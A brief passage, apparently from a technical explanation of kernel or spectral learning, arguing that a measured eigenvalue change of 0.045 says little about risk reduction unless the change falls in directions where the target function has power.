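where λ_i′ are the new eigenvalues. The measured change is therefore only 0.045. Raising the eigenvalue of any other function in the bottom block would give exactly the same 0.045 and leave the risk at about 0.99. The measure records how much the spectrum changed, but the benefit depends on whether the change occurred in a direction where the target has power.
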